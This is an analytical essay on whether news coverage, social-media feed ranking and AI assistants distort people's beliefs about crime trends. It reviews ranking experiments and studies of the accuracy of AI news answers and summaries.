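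People often attribute their beliefs about crime to the media. Velásquez and colleagues cite a 2008 British survey on why people thought crime was higher than two years earlier. Television was a reason for 57% of respondents, newspapers for 48%, and the experiences of people they knew for 24%. This is some evidence that coverage influences beliefs rather than the reverse, but people are poor judges of what has influenced them. In the Reddit experiment, hardly anyone thought a post's position had affected their choices, though it clearly had.

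When people start to give crime a higher priority, their beliefs about the crime trend may not have changed. In Chile, priorities changed clearly without a clear change in beliefs about the trend. For the same reason, the effect of X's algorithm on users' political priorities doesn't show that it changed their beliefs about trends.

The size of the Italian effect also calls for some caution. Among people aged 50 and over, the share naming crime as a priority fell by about 8% of its earlier level when the average viewer's exposure to crime stories fell by 12%. That is a strong response to seeing about two fewer stories a week. Older people's exposure may have fallen more than the average viewer's, or the loss of Berlusconi's political messages may have added to the effect. Younger Italians, who had more sources of news, showed little response in the first year. If that pattern holds elsewhere,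 changing one feed should most affect people who get nearly all their news from it.

### Party loyalty, disorder and experience

Party loyalty is a strong rival explanation for Americans' beliefs about whether crime is rising, since Republicans and Democrats swapped views when the presidency changed hands. It seems to matter much less for fear of crime. In January 2024, Eddy and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats got local crime news about equally often and were almost equally likely to worry about local crime affecting them or their families. That October, Gallup found a 46-point gap between the parties on whether crime in their area had risen. If the amount of crime news were the main influence on both worry and beliefs about the trend, the parties should have been close on both. Republicans and Democrats may have seen different kinds of stories, or heard different politicians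 explain the same ones.

Visible disorder could also affect people's answers. Velásquez and colleagues note that some people may count litter, broken windows or a general lack of respect as crime. Someone who walks past a boarded-up shop every day could then say crime is getting worse while burglary and robbery decline. Disorder could plausibly explain differences between neighbourhoods and part of the gap between app users and others. It is a poor explanation for what happened in Italy, because there is no reason to think streets became tidier just as each region switched to digital television.

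Personal experience also has a large effect. Peruvians who had been victims in the past year were 12 percentage points more likely than others to expect to be victims in the future. But unusually large bad-news stories raised this expectation by only 0.6 points among victims, compared with 1.8 points among everyone else. Gerbner's idea of resonance suggests the opposite. The result fits better with the view that people use the news as a substitute for experience they don't have.

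Velásquez and colleagues conclude that people will become more sensitive to crime news as crime falls, because fewer of them will have been victims. Based on their figures, this change would probably be small. If the share of victims fell from 40% to 20%, the average effect of larger bad-news stories would rise from about 1.3 points to 1.6. If being a victim explains the 12-point difference between victims and others, the same fall in crime would lower the share of people who expect to be victims by 2.4 points. Greater sensitivity to the news would therefore cancel only a small part of that drop.

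Personal experience and news coverage are also hard to fully separate, because people talk to each other. About 71% of Americans at least sometimes get local crime news from friends, family and neighbours, and 70% get it from local news outlets. In Italy, concern among people under 50 eventually fell, more than a year after the switch, and Mastrorocco and Minale suspect that older viewers had influenced them. When a neighbour passes on a story from television or an app, the listener may remember it as something that happened nearby rather than something from the news.

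## Does changing the ranking change what people believe?

Italy's switch to digital television changed which programmes people could watch, so it can't show the effect of ranking. To isolate that effect, researchers have to rank the same pool of posts differently for different people, then compare their beliefs. Several teams have done something close to this since 2020, but most asked about political opinions or feelings towards the other party, and very few asked factual questions.

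### An experiment that scored accuracy

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) did test accuracy in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, using a miniature social network they ran in 2023. They first asked 500 Americans to read 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics, and to upvote, downvote or pass on each one. Half the posts on each topic argued for a claim and half against it. Participants had a 57% chance of upvoting a post that agreed with their existing view and a 24% chance of upvoting one that disagreed. They were also more likely to vote, in either direction, on toxic posts.

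The researchers then used these votes to rank the posts for another 1,000 Americans, half of them liberal and half conservative. Participants rated their belief about each topic from 0 to 100, read a feed of three posts, and rated their belief again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five rankings.

| Ranking | Which three of the 12 posts a reader saw |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
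| Engagement | Those with the most votes, counting up and down together |
| Personalised engagement | Those with the most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
| Bridging-based | Those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Those with the most upvotes from the other side and passes from the reader's own side, added together |

The last ranking is meant to show people inconvenient facts that their own side tends to neglect.

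Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. For the other three, participants forecast whether the S&P 500 share index would close July 2023 lower than it had closed January (it didn't), whether that July would be the hottest on record (it was), and whether President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of the month (it wasn't).

Burton and colleagues measured two kinds of error, where T is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

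collective error = (T − average belief)²

individual error = average of (T − each person's belief)²

For example, suppose half of a group answers 20 and the other half answers 60 about an event that doesn't happen. The average belief is 40, so the collective error is 1,600. The individual error is the average of 400 and 3,600, which is 2,000. The difference of 400 is the variance of the group's answers, a measure of how much its members disagree.

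The personalised engagement feed most resembled those on commercial platforms. Readers gave it the most upvotes and the fewest downvotes, and they rated its posts the most insightful. But they ended up with less accurate beliefs than readers of any other feed, and they disagreed more. So people's satisfaction with a feed may be a poor guide to whether it informs them.

Engagement ranking did much better without personalisation. Readers of the non-personalised engagement feed showed less of both kinds of error than readers of the intelligence-based feed, which produced more accurate beliefs than the random, bridging-based and personalised feeds. The non-personalised engagement feed therefore probably produced the most accurate beliefs, even though readers found its posts the least civil and the most emotional.

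This result makes it hard to blame engagement itself. Unlike the other engagement feed, the personalised one counted only votes from the reader's own side and ignored downvotes, and the experiment can't show which difference mattered. A feed that counts everyone's angry reactions will at least include some posts that the reader's own side dislikes.

Burton and colleagues published the final version (2026) at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. It appears to be a fuller report of the same experiment, not a replication, because the design and number of participants are the same. Its abstract repeats that personalised engagement ranking led to the least accurate beliefs. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, Burton says that intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy compared with both random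 and engagement-based ranking. The 2024 figures show an improvement only over personalised engagement ranking. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* adds that the effects varied greatly by topic and that neither alternative was best in every case.

### What the experiment can and can't establish

The comparisons between rankings are less certain than they look. Burton and colleagues used a computer to draw 10,000 different groups of 100 from the roughly 200 people who read each kind of feed, then calculated how much each group's error had changed. When they compared groups across rankings, those with intelligence-based ranking did better on collective error than those with random ranking 67% of the time, but better than those with non-personalised engagement ranking only 17% of the time.

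Drawing 10,000 groups of 100 from the same 200 people doesn't add any information about those people, and any two groups will share about 50 members. If two rankings had the same effect, chance differences between their readers could still produce any percentage on a single topic, and 10% or 90% would be about as likely as 50%. Averaging over three topics makes extreme results less likely. If errors on the three topics are unrelated, an average at least as far from 50% as 67% would still occur by chance about a third of the time, and one at least as far from 50% as 17% about one time in twenty. So the success of non-personalised engagement ranking, which the researchers had not predicted, is harder to attribute to chance than the success of intelligence-based ranking over a random feed.

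Burton and colleagues counted a hypothesis as partly supported if the favoured ranking won more than 51% of the time against at least one rival. They avoided ordinary significance tests because drawing more groups would have made any difference look significant. Their threshold is low, since each ranking would meet it roughly four times in five even if all five were equally good.

The non-personalised engagement feed's accuracy on the three forecasts also depends on only nine posts, because everyone with that feed saw the same three posts on each topic. If the most provocative posts about the temperature happened to predict a record, they would have moved readers towards the truth, but provocative posts on another subject could easily mislead them.

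Short-term forecasts are also very different from beliefs about slow trends. Participants predicted single events about a month away, whereas a person who thinks crime has risen since 2006 is wrong about something already recorded in official figures. The July temperature question comes closest to testing beliefs about a slow trend, because long-term warming makes record months more likely. But a single month also depends on the weather, so someone could understand the trend and still guess wrong.

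The posts also made arguments, whereas much of what people see about crime is reports of individual events. Participants didn't have to judge how common something was from a selected sample of cases. The experiment therefore shows that a ranking may affect accuracy by changing which arguments people read, but it doesn't test whether people misjudge a trend because a feed shows them too many reports of murders.

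### Switching the algorithm off and on

In the best-known experiment on real feeds, Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to replace some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 American election. These users saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. This looked like good evidence that ranking has little influence on political attitudes.

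An experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. Switching the algorithm on made people 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as crime and immigration, while switching it off changed the figure by less than one point. A small sample can't explain this difference, because about 3,760 participants started with the algorithmic feed and only about 1,200 with the chronological one. The larger group is big enough to rule out a full reversal of 4.7 points.

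Switching the algorithm on also changed opinions about current events. Participants became 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The switch had no detectable effect on how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other one.

The asymmetry is probably due in part to the new accounts that people follow and keep following after they switch the algorithm off. Participants who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found that these participants' chronological feeds after the experiment would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. This comparison used the roughly 600 participants who recorded their feeds at the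 end of the study, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

This explanation also fits other experiments that Gauthier and colleagues mention, in which people stopped using Facebook. Leaving the platform removes posts from followed accounts as well as those an algorithm adds, and in 2018 it reduced political polarisation.

However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence. Only 24% of participants used it before the study, and choosing it took some effort because the algorithmic feed was the default. These users were slightly older and better educated than the others. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as users wanting to control what they saw.

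The algorithm also showed people less journalism. Posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from about 22% to 27%. A user who switches the algorithm on may therefore see fewer newspaper reports of individual crimes and more political argument about crime. That could make crime a higher priority for the user without changing their estimate of how much crime there is.

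### Estimating a base rate on Bluesky

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady and colleagues (2026) asked people to estimate the base rates of posts on a social network, not of events in the world. They recruited 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, participants used an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified extremity" feed, which gave a lower rank to toxic posts and to people who post unusually often.

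The engagement-based feed did amplify contentious material. It had about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more after it, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that 'diversifying' social feeds cut exposure to toxic content*. It also had more toxic posts.

Each week, participants estimated what percentage of all posts on Bluesky were political, emotional or toxic. Brady and colleagues compared these estimates with the actual percentages, which they calculated by running software classifiers on a stream of all public posts. If people treated their own feed as a fair sample of Bluesky, those with the engagement-based feed should have given higher estimates of political and toxic content, because they saw more of it.

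Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated the share of political posts by about 37 percentage points and the share of toxic posts by about 33. People with the engagement-based feed overestimated these shares by about 3 and 4 points less, respectively. After the election, the differences between the two groups shrank to about 1 point and were no longer statistically significant.

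A positive score means that a user overestimated how common political and toxic posts were. The engagement-based feed lowered scores that were well above zero, so its users' estimates were slightly more accurate. Brady and colleagues describe this as lower accuracy in parts of their supplement, but that doesn't match how they define their scores.

The large overestimates may come partly from how they were measured, since participants and software can easily disagree about what counts as political or toxic. The comparison between feeds is more reliable because the researchers subtracted the same actual percentages from everyone's answers.

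It is unclear why seeing more toxic posts would lower people's estimates. Perhaps people became used to hostile posts and began to count only the worst ones as toxic. That would be the reverse of what Levari and colleagues found when threatening faces became rare and participants began to see neutral faces as threatening. Alternatively, users may have suspected that their feed favoured hostile posts and overcorrected. Brady and colleagues didn't test either explanation. Their result is still evidence against the idea that seeing more of something in a feed always makes people think it is more common.

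### Beliefs about what other people think

Brady and colleagues also asked each participant how acceptable other Bluesky users would find it if the participant posted toxic political content. They compared these answers with participants' own views on whether it was acceptable for others to post it.

Published accounts differ on the direction of the error. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", which would mean they thought others were more tolerant than was true. The paper's supplement reports the opposite. People with the engagement-based feed underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts, rating that acceptance about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people with the chronological feed did.

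The two groups made errors of similar size. Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated other users' tolerance by about 2 points, and those with the engagement-based feed underestimated it by about 3. So the ranking clearly changed what people believed about this norm, but there is little evidence here that it made their beliefs much less accurate.

People with the engagement-based feed came to think that their own party disliked the other party more, especially after the election, which is closer to what critics of engagement-based ranking would expect. They also saw more outrage, but didn't infer that there were more toxic posts. It seems that the same feed can push different beliefs in different directions, so we can't predict its effect on beliefs about crime just by counting the crime stories in it.

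Brady and colleagues found no reliable sign that showing people less contentious content helped them estimate more accurately how common it was. Users of the diversified feed were about as wrong as users of the engagement-based feed, even where the two feeds differed most. However, those differences were small. Feeds that had changed a lot contained only about 2.5 percentage points less contentious content than feeds that had changed little.

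About 1,475 participants completed the study, about 500 for each feed. A reviewer of Brady and colleagues' original plan warned that this would be too few to detect the small effects on political attitudes that earlier experiments had found. For example, an experiment by Ro'ee Levy with more than 17,000 people found effects of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations on polarisation. Brady and colleagues responded by concentrating on perceptions, which they expected to change more easily. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not apply to other platforms.

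### Reordering hostile posts and adding news

Replacing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one changes many things about the feed at once. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested the narrower idea that feeds polarise people by showing them particular kinds of hostile content. They used a language model to identify posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour, and a browser extension to move those posts up or down the feed.

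Moving these posts down for ten days made people about 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer", which runs from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Ranking can therefore change how people feel within days if it targets the right posts. But someone may come to dislike Republicans less without changing their factual beliefs about immigration or crime.

The longest of these experiments did measure knowledge. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed the feeds of 9,386 Americans on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One moved up posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and another replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats would probably find valuable.

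Together, the five alternatives reduced polarisation, measured as the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party, by about 1.5 points on the thermometer. Stray and colleagues note that polarisation in the United States has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so this reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, and reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

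None of the five alternatives had a significant effect on news knowledge. Surprisingly, this includes one that was designed to increase it. It added stories matched to each user's interests, from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. It did reduce polarisation, by 0.044 standard deviations.

The experiment detected a small change in polarisation, so it would probably have detected a large gain in knowledge, but it could easily have missed a small gain. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, and the browser extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Many participants may also have learned the main news elsewhere. Knowing the news is also different from knowing about trends, because a person could follow every major story about crime and still not know how the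 murder rate has changed over ten years.

### What the experiments measured

The table gives the outcome from each experiment that comes closest to a belief about the world.

| Experiment | Time with the changed feed | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton and colleagues | One sitting | Accuracy of three forecasts | Least accurate with personalised engagement ranking, probably most accurate with the non-personalised kind |
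| Guess and colleagues | Part of the 2020 election period | Political attitudes | No detectable change when the algorithm was off |
| Gauthier and colleagues | About seven weeks | Priority given to issues such as crime | Up 4.7 points when switched on, no detectable change when switched off |
| Brady and colleagues | Eight weeks | Estimated share of toxic posts on Bluesky | Overestimate about 4 points smaller with engagement-based ranking, before the election only |
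| Piccardi and colleagues | Ten days | Feelings towards the other party | About 2.1 points warmer with hostile posts moved down |
| Stray and colleagues | Up to about five months | News knowledge | No detectable change |

Only Brady and colleagues compared people's estimates with a measured base rate. None of the six experiments reported how ranking affected beliefs about any long-run trend, such as in crime or disease. So they provide no direct evidence on whether engagement-based ranking distorts such beliefs.

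### Why a real effect might not show up

These experiments could have missed a real effect of feeds on beliefs about trends, partly because they were short. Suppose a feed raises the share of its users who think crime is rising by one percentage point a year. The effect would be about 0.13 points after seven weeks, far too small for any of these studies to detect, but 10 points after ten years. This assumes that the effect accumulates. In Peru, the effect of large crime stories had practically disappeared by the following month, and an effect that fades that fast would never reach 10 points, however long people used the feed.

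People also learn about crime from many other places. In the experiment by Burton and colleagues, participants read nothing but their three posts between their first and second answers, which may be why the differences between feeds looked large. In ordinary life, a ranking might substantially affect the few people who rely on a single feed but hardly affect the average participant.

Ranking may also affect people whose own feeds don't change. For example, suppose newspapers publish more crime stories because ranked feeds promote them, and this adds 10 percentage points to the share of people who think crime is rising. Suppose that using a ranked feed adds another 2 points among the people who use one. An experiment that switches some people to a chronological feed would measure the 2 points but miss the other 10, because both groups read the same newspapers and talk to the same neighbours.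 Stray and colleagues similarly expect that polarisation would fall more than in their own results if a platform changed its ranking for everybody, because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to post different things.

These explanations can be used to dismiss any null result, so they need independent evidence. Gauthier and colleagues provide some evidence for lasting follows, since they found an effect from switching the algorithm on and observed people following new accounts. The case for a large effect that everyone shares is much weaker, at least for crime, because Americans didn't become more likely to think crime was rising as ranked feeds spread. If feeds merely replaced the influence of television news, they would not have made the public any more wrong than it already was.

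### The sceptical case

In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) argue that public debate greatly exaggerates the harm done by false and extremist content on social media. They say that most people see little of it, that those who see a lot have usually sought it out, and that there is little good evidence that it is a major cause of wider social problems.

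The evidence on exposure is strong. Untrustworthy websites received about 6% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. On Twitter, 1% of users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from such sites. Russian propaganda reached as many as 126 million Americans on Facebook before that election, but it made up only 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds.

Budak and colleagues cite a survey in which Americans estimated that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. If the exposure studies are even roughly right, that estimate is far too high. Budak and colleagues suggest that news reports may contribute to the error by giving huge absolute numbers without a total to compare them with. This is similar to a newspaper reporting individual murders without the murder rate, except that the alarming stories are about social media.

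However, Budak and colleagues' argument about exposure doesn't apply to accurate crime stories, and they explicitly leave alarmist and sensational content out of their review. Accurate reports can also mislead people about a trend, so we can infer very little about how many people misjudge the trend from evidence that few people see misinformation.

Other parts of the sceptical case do apply here. Budak and colleagues argue that users' own demand explains more of their exposure to harmful content than algorithms do. Demand probably matters for crime news too, since people choose to click on it. Budak and colleagues also note that the effects of a message tend to fade quickly and that competing messages weaken them. This is a serious objection to the idea that a feed's small effects add up over many years.

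Later experiments have answered part of this argument. Gauthier and colleagues showed that earlier studies could have missed political effects because they only switched algorithms off. They also found that X's algorithm showed users more posts by political activists, whereas Budak and colleagues had concluded that algorithms on average push people towards moderate content. Both may be right, because the earlier research mostly concerned other platforms and more extreme material. Experiments by Piccardi and colleagues and by Stray and colleagues showed that ranking can change how people feel about the other party, but the changes were small. None of this work contradicts the finding that few people see much false news.

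### How to test beliefs about a trend

To get the missing evidence on beliefs about trends, researchers could change how people's feeds are ranked and ask them, before and after, how the murder rate has changed over the past year and the past ten years. The experiment would have to be very large. If half of people think crime is rising, a study using a single survey would need about 10,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 2 percentage points. With about 600 in each group, the number who started with X's chronological feed in the study by Gauthier and colleagues, it could reliably detect only shifts of about 8 points or more. Surveying the same people before and after would allow a study to use fewer participants, though not many fewer if many of them are guessing.

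The study would also need to switch the algorithm on for people who haven't been using it, because those who have may still follow the accounts and hold the beliefs they picked up from it. People without ranked feeds are getting harder to find as those feeds become the default. Even a very large experiment of this kind would miss any effect that ranking has on everyone at once. To measure that, researchers would need whole regions or countries to change their feeds at different times, as Italian regions did when they switched to digital television.

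## What changes when an AI assistant delivers the news?

The ranking experiments changed which posts people saw first, but participants still had a list to scroll through. An AI assistant gives people one written answer instead. When somebody asks about the news, the assistant usually searches the web, retrieves a few pages and writes its answer from them, with links to some of its sources. If it doesn't search, it relies on what the model learned from its training data, which ends at a fixed date.

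A feed user who sees eight reports of murders and one table of statistics can notice the mix and allow for it. Someone who reads an assistant's answer sees only the conclusion. If the assistant says "crime is rising" because it treated eight murder reports as representative of the city, the reader can't see those reports and correct for the error. But an assistant can also look up the murder rate for the past ten years. Whether the user learns the trend depends on how they phrase the question, which pages the search returns, what information from those pages is included in the answer, and how old the figures are.

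### "Is crime rising?"

Suppose a resident of the invented city where murders fell from 300 to about 180 a year asks two assistants whether crime is rising.

One assistant searches this week's news. The city still has three or four murders a week, so the search returns reports of several killings, a councillor's demand for more police, and an article about a rise in murders from 15 to 18 last month. The assistant answers that violent crime is a growing concern and that murders are up 20% in a month. The answer is faithful to the sources, but two such months typically differ by five or six murders by chance alone, so the resident can learn practically nothing about the trend from a rise of three.

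The other assistant retrieves the police department's yearly totals and answers that the murder rate has fallen by 40% in ten years, from 10 to 6 per 100,000 people.

Official figures can also mislead, because they arrive late. An assistant that relied on the FBI's full-year figures in July 2026 would have had nothing newer than 2024. On the same timetable, somebody who asked in the summer of 2021 would have got figures for 2019 and missed the sharp rise in murders in 2020. Old figures are less misleading when a trend is steady. In the invented city, a murder rate two years out of date would be 6.6 instead of 6, but the direction of the trend would still be right.

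A system can also combine figures that aren't comparable. For 2024, the redesigned American victimisation survey gave an estimate of violent crime 23% higher than the old version did. An assistant that compared the two would report a 23% increase, even though both estimates are for the same year. A good answer would use a single series, state the year it ends, and add any preliminary counts since then.

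A chatbot's answers can change with the news even when the question is about something that changes slowly. Fortune (2025) describes a large study, led by Sarah Cen, of chatbots' answers about the 2024 American election. After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, Biden's scores dropped for almost every adjective except "incompetent". A politician's character hardly changes in a few weeks, so news coverage is a plausible cause, though the researchers caution that they haven't shown this.

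### How the question affects the sources

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined 151,872 answers about the 2026 American midterm elections from seven systems, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries. The questions came from searches that Google suggests to users.

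When questions repeated political attacks on candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia supplied 4% of the citations, compared with 18% across all questions, while local news supplied 31%, compared with 17%. Partisan outlets' share also rose, but only to 8.3%. The researchers' questions caused this shift, rather than differences between the AI systems.

Questions about crime may well work the same way. "Why is crime out of control here?" resembles the wording of news reports and opinion pieces, while "How has the murder rate changed since 2016?" resembles the title of a statistical table. Someone who already thinks crime is rising is more likely to type the first question, and so to get pages that support that belief.

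### How often answers about the news are wrong

One of the largest tests of AI assistants' news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems, such as crediting a broadcaster with a false claim it never made, were the most common, at 31%. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants had them in fewer than 25%. The EBU (2025) reported in its press release that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems, including outdated information.

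The 20% figure matters most for beliefs about trends, because an answer with a bad citation can still give the right murder rate. The broadcasters had an interest in the result, since assistants compete with them for audiences and the EBU was pressing regulators to act. The assistants were already improving, and on questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC study to 37%, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

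The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but the newer figures come mostly from tests on American elections. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covers a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested answers to voters' questions in selected states. The table shows their results beside those for the seven systems.

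| Test | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, in Bloomberg Government | At least one factual error, election questions | Nearly 36% |
| ISD | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| ISD | Outdated | 6% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Wrong or outdated on a stated fact, questions on how to vote | 13.9% |
| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | Could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline | 5.9% |
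| Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner | At least one clear factual error, all questions | 5.1% |

There is no single error rate for AI assistants. The highest figure for factual errors is about seven times the lowest, and the tests used different questions, systems and definitions. More than half of the failures ISD recorded were incomplete or unclear answers rather than false ones. Error rates also differed widely between assistants. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner found that about a third of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave voters incomplete and inconsistent answers even as their accuracy improved.

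We can't apply these rates to questions about crime trends. An outdated answer does less harm for these questions, because last year's murder rate is nearly right, while last year's deadline may make a voter lose their vote. But trend questions can be harder to answer, because the assistant may have to find and compare several figures instead of reading a deadline from one official page.

### Finding the figure

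Assistants used to be very bad at retrieving official statistics. *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data* (Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues) describes a 2025 US government pilot that tested ChatGPT and Gemini on questions with exact numerical answers, such as what percentage of adults in a Massachusetts county had visited a dentist in 2018. The models correctly answered only 2.1% of the questions about health statistics and none of those about federal spending.

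The models could read the data but had trouble reaching it, because many federal websites load their figures with code that search tools don't run. When the researchers gave the models the response that the government's database would have returned, the models picked out the correct value nearly every time. After the researchers built a direct connection to each database, using a standard called the Model Context Protocol, accuracy rose from 18% to 95%.

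Some failed searches looked successful. Mendoza and colleagues warn that a user might see a link to the official health website and trust a number that the model had retrieved wrongly or falsely credited to that site. A wrong figure with an official link could entrench a misperception more than a news story about one murder would.

These models are now old. Newer assistants that can run code and operate websites probably do better, but they may still have the same weakness. Tyagi, Blagg and Gutierrez, researchers at the Urban Institute, found that models explained concepts in education and workforce statistics well, but that quality dropped sharply when a question needed a specific number. National murder rates should be easier to find than enrolment at one school, because many news articles repeat them, but murder rates for a small city may be much harder to find.

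Several organisations are building better connections between chatbots and data sources. The US Census Bureau is using the same protocol to help chatbots draw on public data, according to FedScoop, and USAFacts offers a tool that lets Claude users ask about government data (*AI & Tech*). OpenAI arranged for ChatGPT to show vote counts from the Associated Press and voting rules from the organisation Democracy Works, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). An assistant's maker could do the same for crime by having the assistant search the official series whenever a user asks whether crime is rising.

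### What the answer keeps

An assistant that finds the right page still has to shorten it, and the summary can claim more than the source. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. It looked for three kinds of overstatement: dropping a quantity, so that "75% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve"; turning a past result into a present fact; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

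Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts. When the model was told to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts in this respect. In a separate comparison using full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts' summaries.

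Claims about trends depend on the details that these summaries lost. "Robberies rose in two districts in March" could become "robbery is rising", which covers more places and doesn't tell the reader whether the rise lasted a month or a decade. Peters and Chin-Yee point out that broad statements aren't always wrong. If "murders fell by 18% in 2025" became "murder is falling", for example, the reader may still get the right idea. They tested summaries of research papers, not crime reports, and the newest models they tested date from early 2025.

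News may pass through several AI systems before anybody reads it, for instance when one summarises an article and another answers a question from the summary. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested an extreme case. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word article about a plan to renovate libraries and told it to pass on the important parts. They then gave the result to a fresh copy of the model, and repeated this 100 times.

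On average, about nine of the article's 26 details survived, always including the name of the city. Percentages, quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" disappeared much faster, with half typically gone within one to three retellings. These early losses matter most because many real articles may go through two or three retellings, but few go through 100.

The researchers also tested readers, and those who saw the original article answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for those who saw the final version. Most readers of the final version still knew how much the city would spend and what share of residents approved, but only 2% knew how many jobs the plan would create. A summary of a crime article could lose the trend in the same way if it keeps this year's number of murders as the main fact and drops the figure from ten years ago as a supporting detail.

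In a related test about artificial sweeteners, people found the retold text more credible than the original, whether the original was cautious or very confident. Both versions became moderately confident in tone when retold. People may therefore trust an answer more after it no longer includes the evidence they would need to check it.

### Bad news in retellings

Ranked feeds tend to favour angry posts, and early research suggested that language models might favour bad news too. In 2023, Acerbi and Stubbersfield had ChatGPT summarise stories in chains like those in the library experiment, and measured which details survived. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* reports that the model in that 2023 study retained negative details, much as people do. In the later paper's own study, 1,068 people rated the overall emotion of retold stories, which stayed stable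 in ChatGPT's versions. Both results could be correct if the model kept negative details but added material that balanced them.

Tests on newer systems suggest that assistants often make the news calmer. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that in 96% of cases, anxious posts about changing jobs were still anxious after 100 retellings. When they then asked the model to write the message for a human reader, only 27% remained anxious and more than half became hopeful.

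*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compared AI summaries of real news articles with the originals. The chance that a summary of a negative article was less negative than the original ranged from 31% for right-leaning outlets to 41% for centrist ones. Summaries reduced fear less often, in 17% to 27% of the articles that expressed it, depending on the outlet's politics.

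The exceptions are more worrying for beliefs about trends. The researchers closely examined 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three AI summaries all did, and 159 neutral articles whose summaries were all more negative. The summaries mostly kept the criticism and dropped the context that softened it. In an article about crime, that context is often the trend itself, as in "murders rose last month but remain far below their level ten years ago".

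A calm tone doesn't correct for a biased selection of stories. An assistant can describe this week's four murders without a single alarming word and still not tell the reader how common murder is. Calm wording could therefore reduce fear without correcting any misperception about the murder rate.

### Correcting a false belief

Assistants can sometimes correct people. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compared chatbots with search engines on falsehoods spread by governments. Chatbots showed users these falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary results, though they still challenged the falsehoods most of the time. Many people who read those summaries had not chosen to consult an assistant.

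A chatbot can also respond to a person's own reasons for a belief, which a newspaper article can't. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that conversations with an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that models persuade because they produce "facts or factual claims" and explain them clearly. A clear explanation would also make an incorrect murder rate more convincing.

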